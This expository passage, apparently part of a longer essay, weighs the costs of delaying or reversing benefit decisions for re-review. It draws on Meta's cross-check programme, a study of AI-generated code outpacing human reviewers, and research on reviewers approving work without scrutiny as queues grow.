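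Suppose caseworkers decide to stop 100 payments of $20 a day, and ten of these decisions are wrong. If the office delays all 100 decisions by two days for re-review, it pays $3,600 to the 90 people who were no longer entitled to it. If it stops the payments first and re-reviews afterwards, the ten people whose payments were wrongly stopped go without $400 in total, which the office can repay two days later. Stopping first looks much cheaper, unless missing two days' money does lasting harm, such as a bounced rent payment. Delaying is worthwhile if that harm averages more than $320 for each person whose payments would be wrongly stopped.

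With a re-review time of half a day, the figure falls to $80. A short queue therefore makes it affordable to hold more decisions.

Acting before the re-review makes sense when the office can reverse a decision fully and quickly. This is usually true of monthly renewals, and because the payment has already been running for months, holding up a renewal for its scheduled re-review would make the claimant wait for money only because the office was being cautious. It makes more sense to wait when a decision's effects would outlast the correction, as with an eviction, an operation or an arrest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar division for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It sorts their actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks the dangerous actions and allows the low-risk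 ones, and a person decides the rest.

Acting on a decision before re-review works only if someone later corrects it. Holding the decision until re-review leaves the existing situation in place, which can also be harmful.

### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, delayed decisions on a very large scale through its cross-check programme, which gives certain posts extra human review before Meta removes them for breaking its rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined the programme in 2022. Cross-check is a well-documented example of what happens when a company promises more second reviews than its staff can carry out, although it isn't periodic and its reviewers aren't blinded.

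One part of the programme covered posts by listed users, including politicians, celebrities and business partners. A post could go through as many as five reviews and stayed visible throughout. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, Meta aimed to complete the first extra review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the possible violation. A final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days.

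Leaving posts up until they could be re-reviewed worked badly on social media, because a post gets most of its views while it is new. In one case, a famous footballer posted intimate images of another person without consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views, and Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. Removing the images later couldn't undo that harm, whereas Meta could have restored a post that it had hidden by mistake.

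Another part of the programme covered posts that an algorithm selected from all users. Reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first, and if they didn't reach a selected post within two to four days, Meta applied its original decision. Reviewers found that about 70% to 80% of the selected posts they checked were within the rules. Many of the posts they didn't reach in time were therefore probably within the rules too, and Meta removed them because the queue was too long.

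The Oversight Board found that Meta persistently had more eligible posts than it could review. Neither a long hold nor a time limit solves that problem, because the hold left harmful posts up and the time limit took harmless ones down. The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove posts with severe violations during the extra review, and provide enough reviewers for the posts it selects.

Meta also couldn't show whether the delays had led to better decisions. It judged the programme by how often reviewers overturned the first decision, which ranged from 30% to 90% for listed users, and gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether the final decisions were more accurate. As with the referral studies in medicine, a high rate of changed decisions doesn't show that the changes were right.

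### When AI produces more than people can check

AI assistance can overload reviewers by giving them more work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. A colleague normally reviewed each change before it went into the product.

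The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote around three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than similar changes by the same developers.

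An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, and developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes. He et al. take the reversal rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can miss defects that surface slowly. Reviewers also commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, so they don't seem to have been approving AI work without scrutiny because it came from AI. The volume of changes seems a likelier cause. The evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, where reviewers looked at each change once, before it took effect.

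*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time a proper review takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. A re-reviewer who needs 48 minutes per claim can do ten in an eight-hour day. If the office requires 20, each claim gets 24 minutes. The paper cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

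### Approval without scrutiny

When re-reviewers skim, the cost doesn't appear in the office's accounts. Suppose the office pays for 158 re-reviews a month, as the 6.3-month interval requires, and the re-reviewer approves a quarter of them without opening the payslip. Each month, the office then spends about $1,580 on re-reviews that never took place and adds about 40 empty approvals to its files.

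Tiredness and habit are likely causes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar approval requests from AI assistants, and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An organisation could easily mistake a long record of approvals for growing trust in the AI system. These are people's own accounts, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

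Skimming can also be a sensible response to a long queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it, so a reviewer should check a case only if its chance of error is above some threshold. The threshold rises with the cost of delay. In one example, risky cases become more common and the queue gets longer. The threshold then rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so reviewers check less when there are more errors to find. The misread payslip would fall below either threshold because the claim looks routine.

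*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers track how acceptance rates change as people tire, move staff between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and remove targets that reward volume. These are mostly proposals, but dropping the monthly target would be a cheap first step. Acceptance rates are harder to interpret, so the office could also plant errors to check whether a re-reviewer was still paying attention.

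If the office can't afford enough re-reviewers, it should usually re-review each case less often rather than less thoroughly. Suppose its staff have time for either 100 full re-reviews a month, each with an 80% chance of catching an error, or 200 half-length ones, each with a 40% chance. With full re-reviews every ten months, an error lasts 7.5 months on average. With half-length ones every five months, it lasts ten months, even if an earlier miss doesn't make the next re-review more likely to miss the same error. The half-length re-reviews would be better only if they caught more than half the errors. That is possible when most errors are obvious, but a re-reviewer who never has time to open a payslip will always miss a bonus recorded on it.
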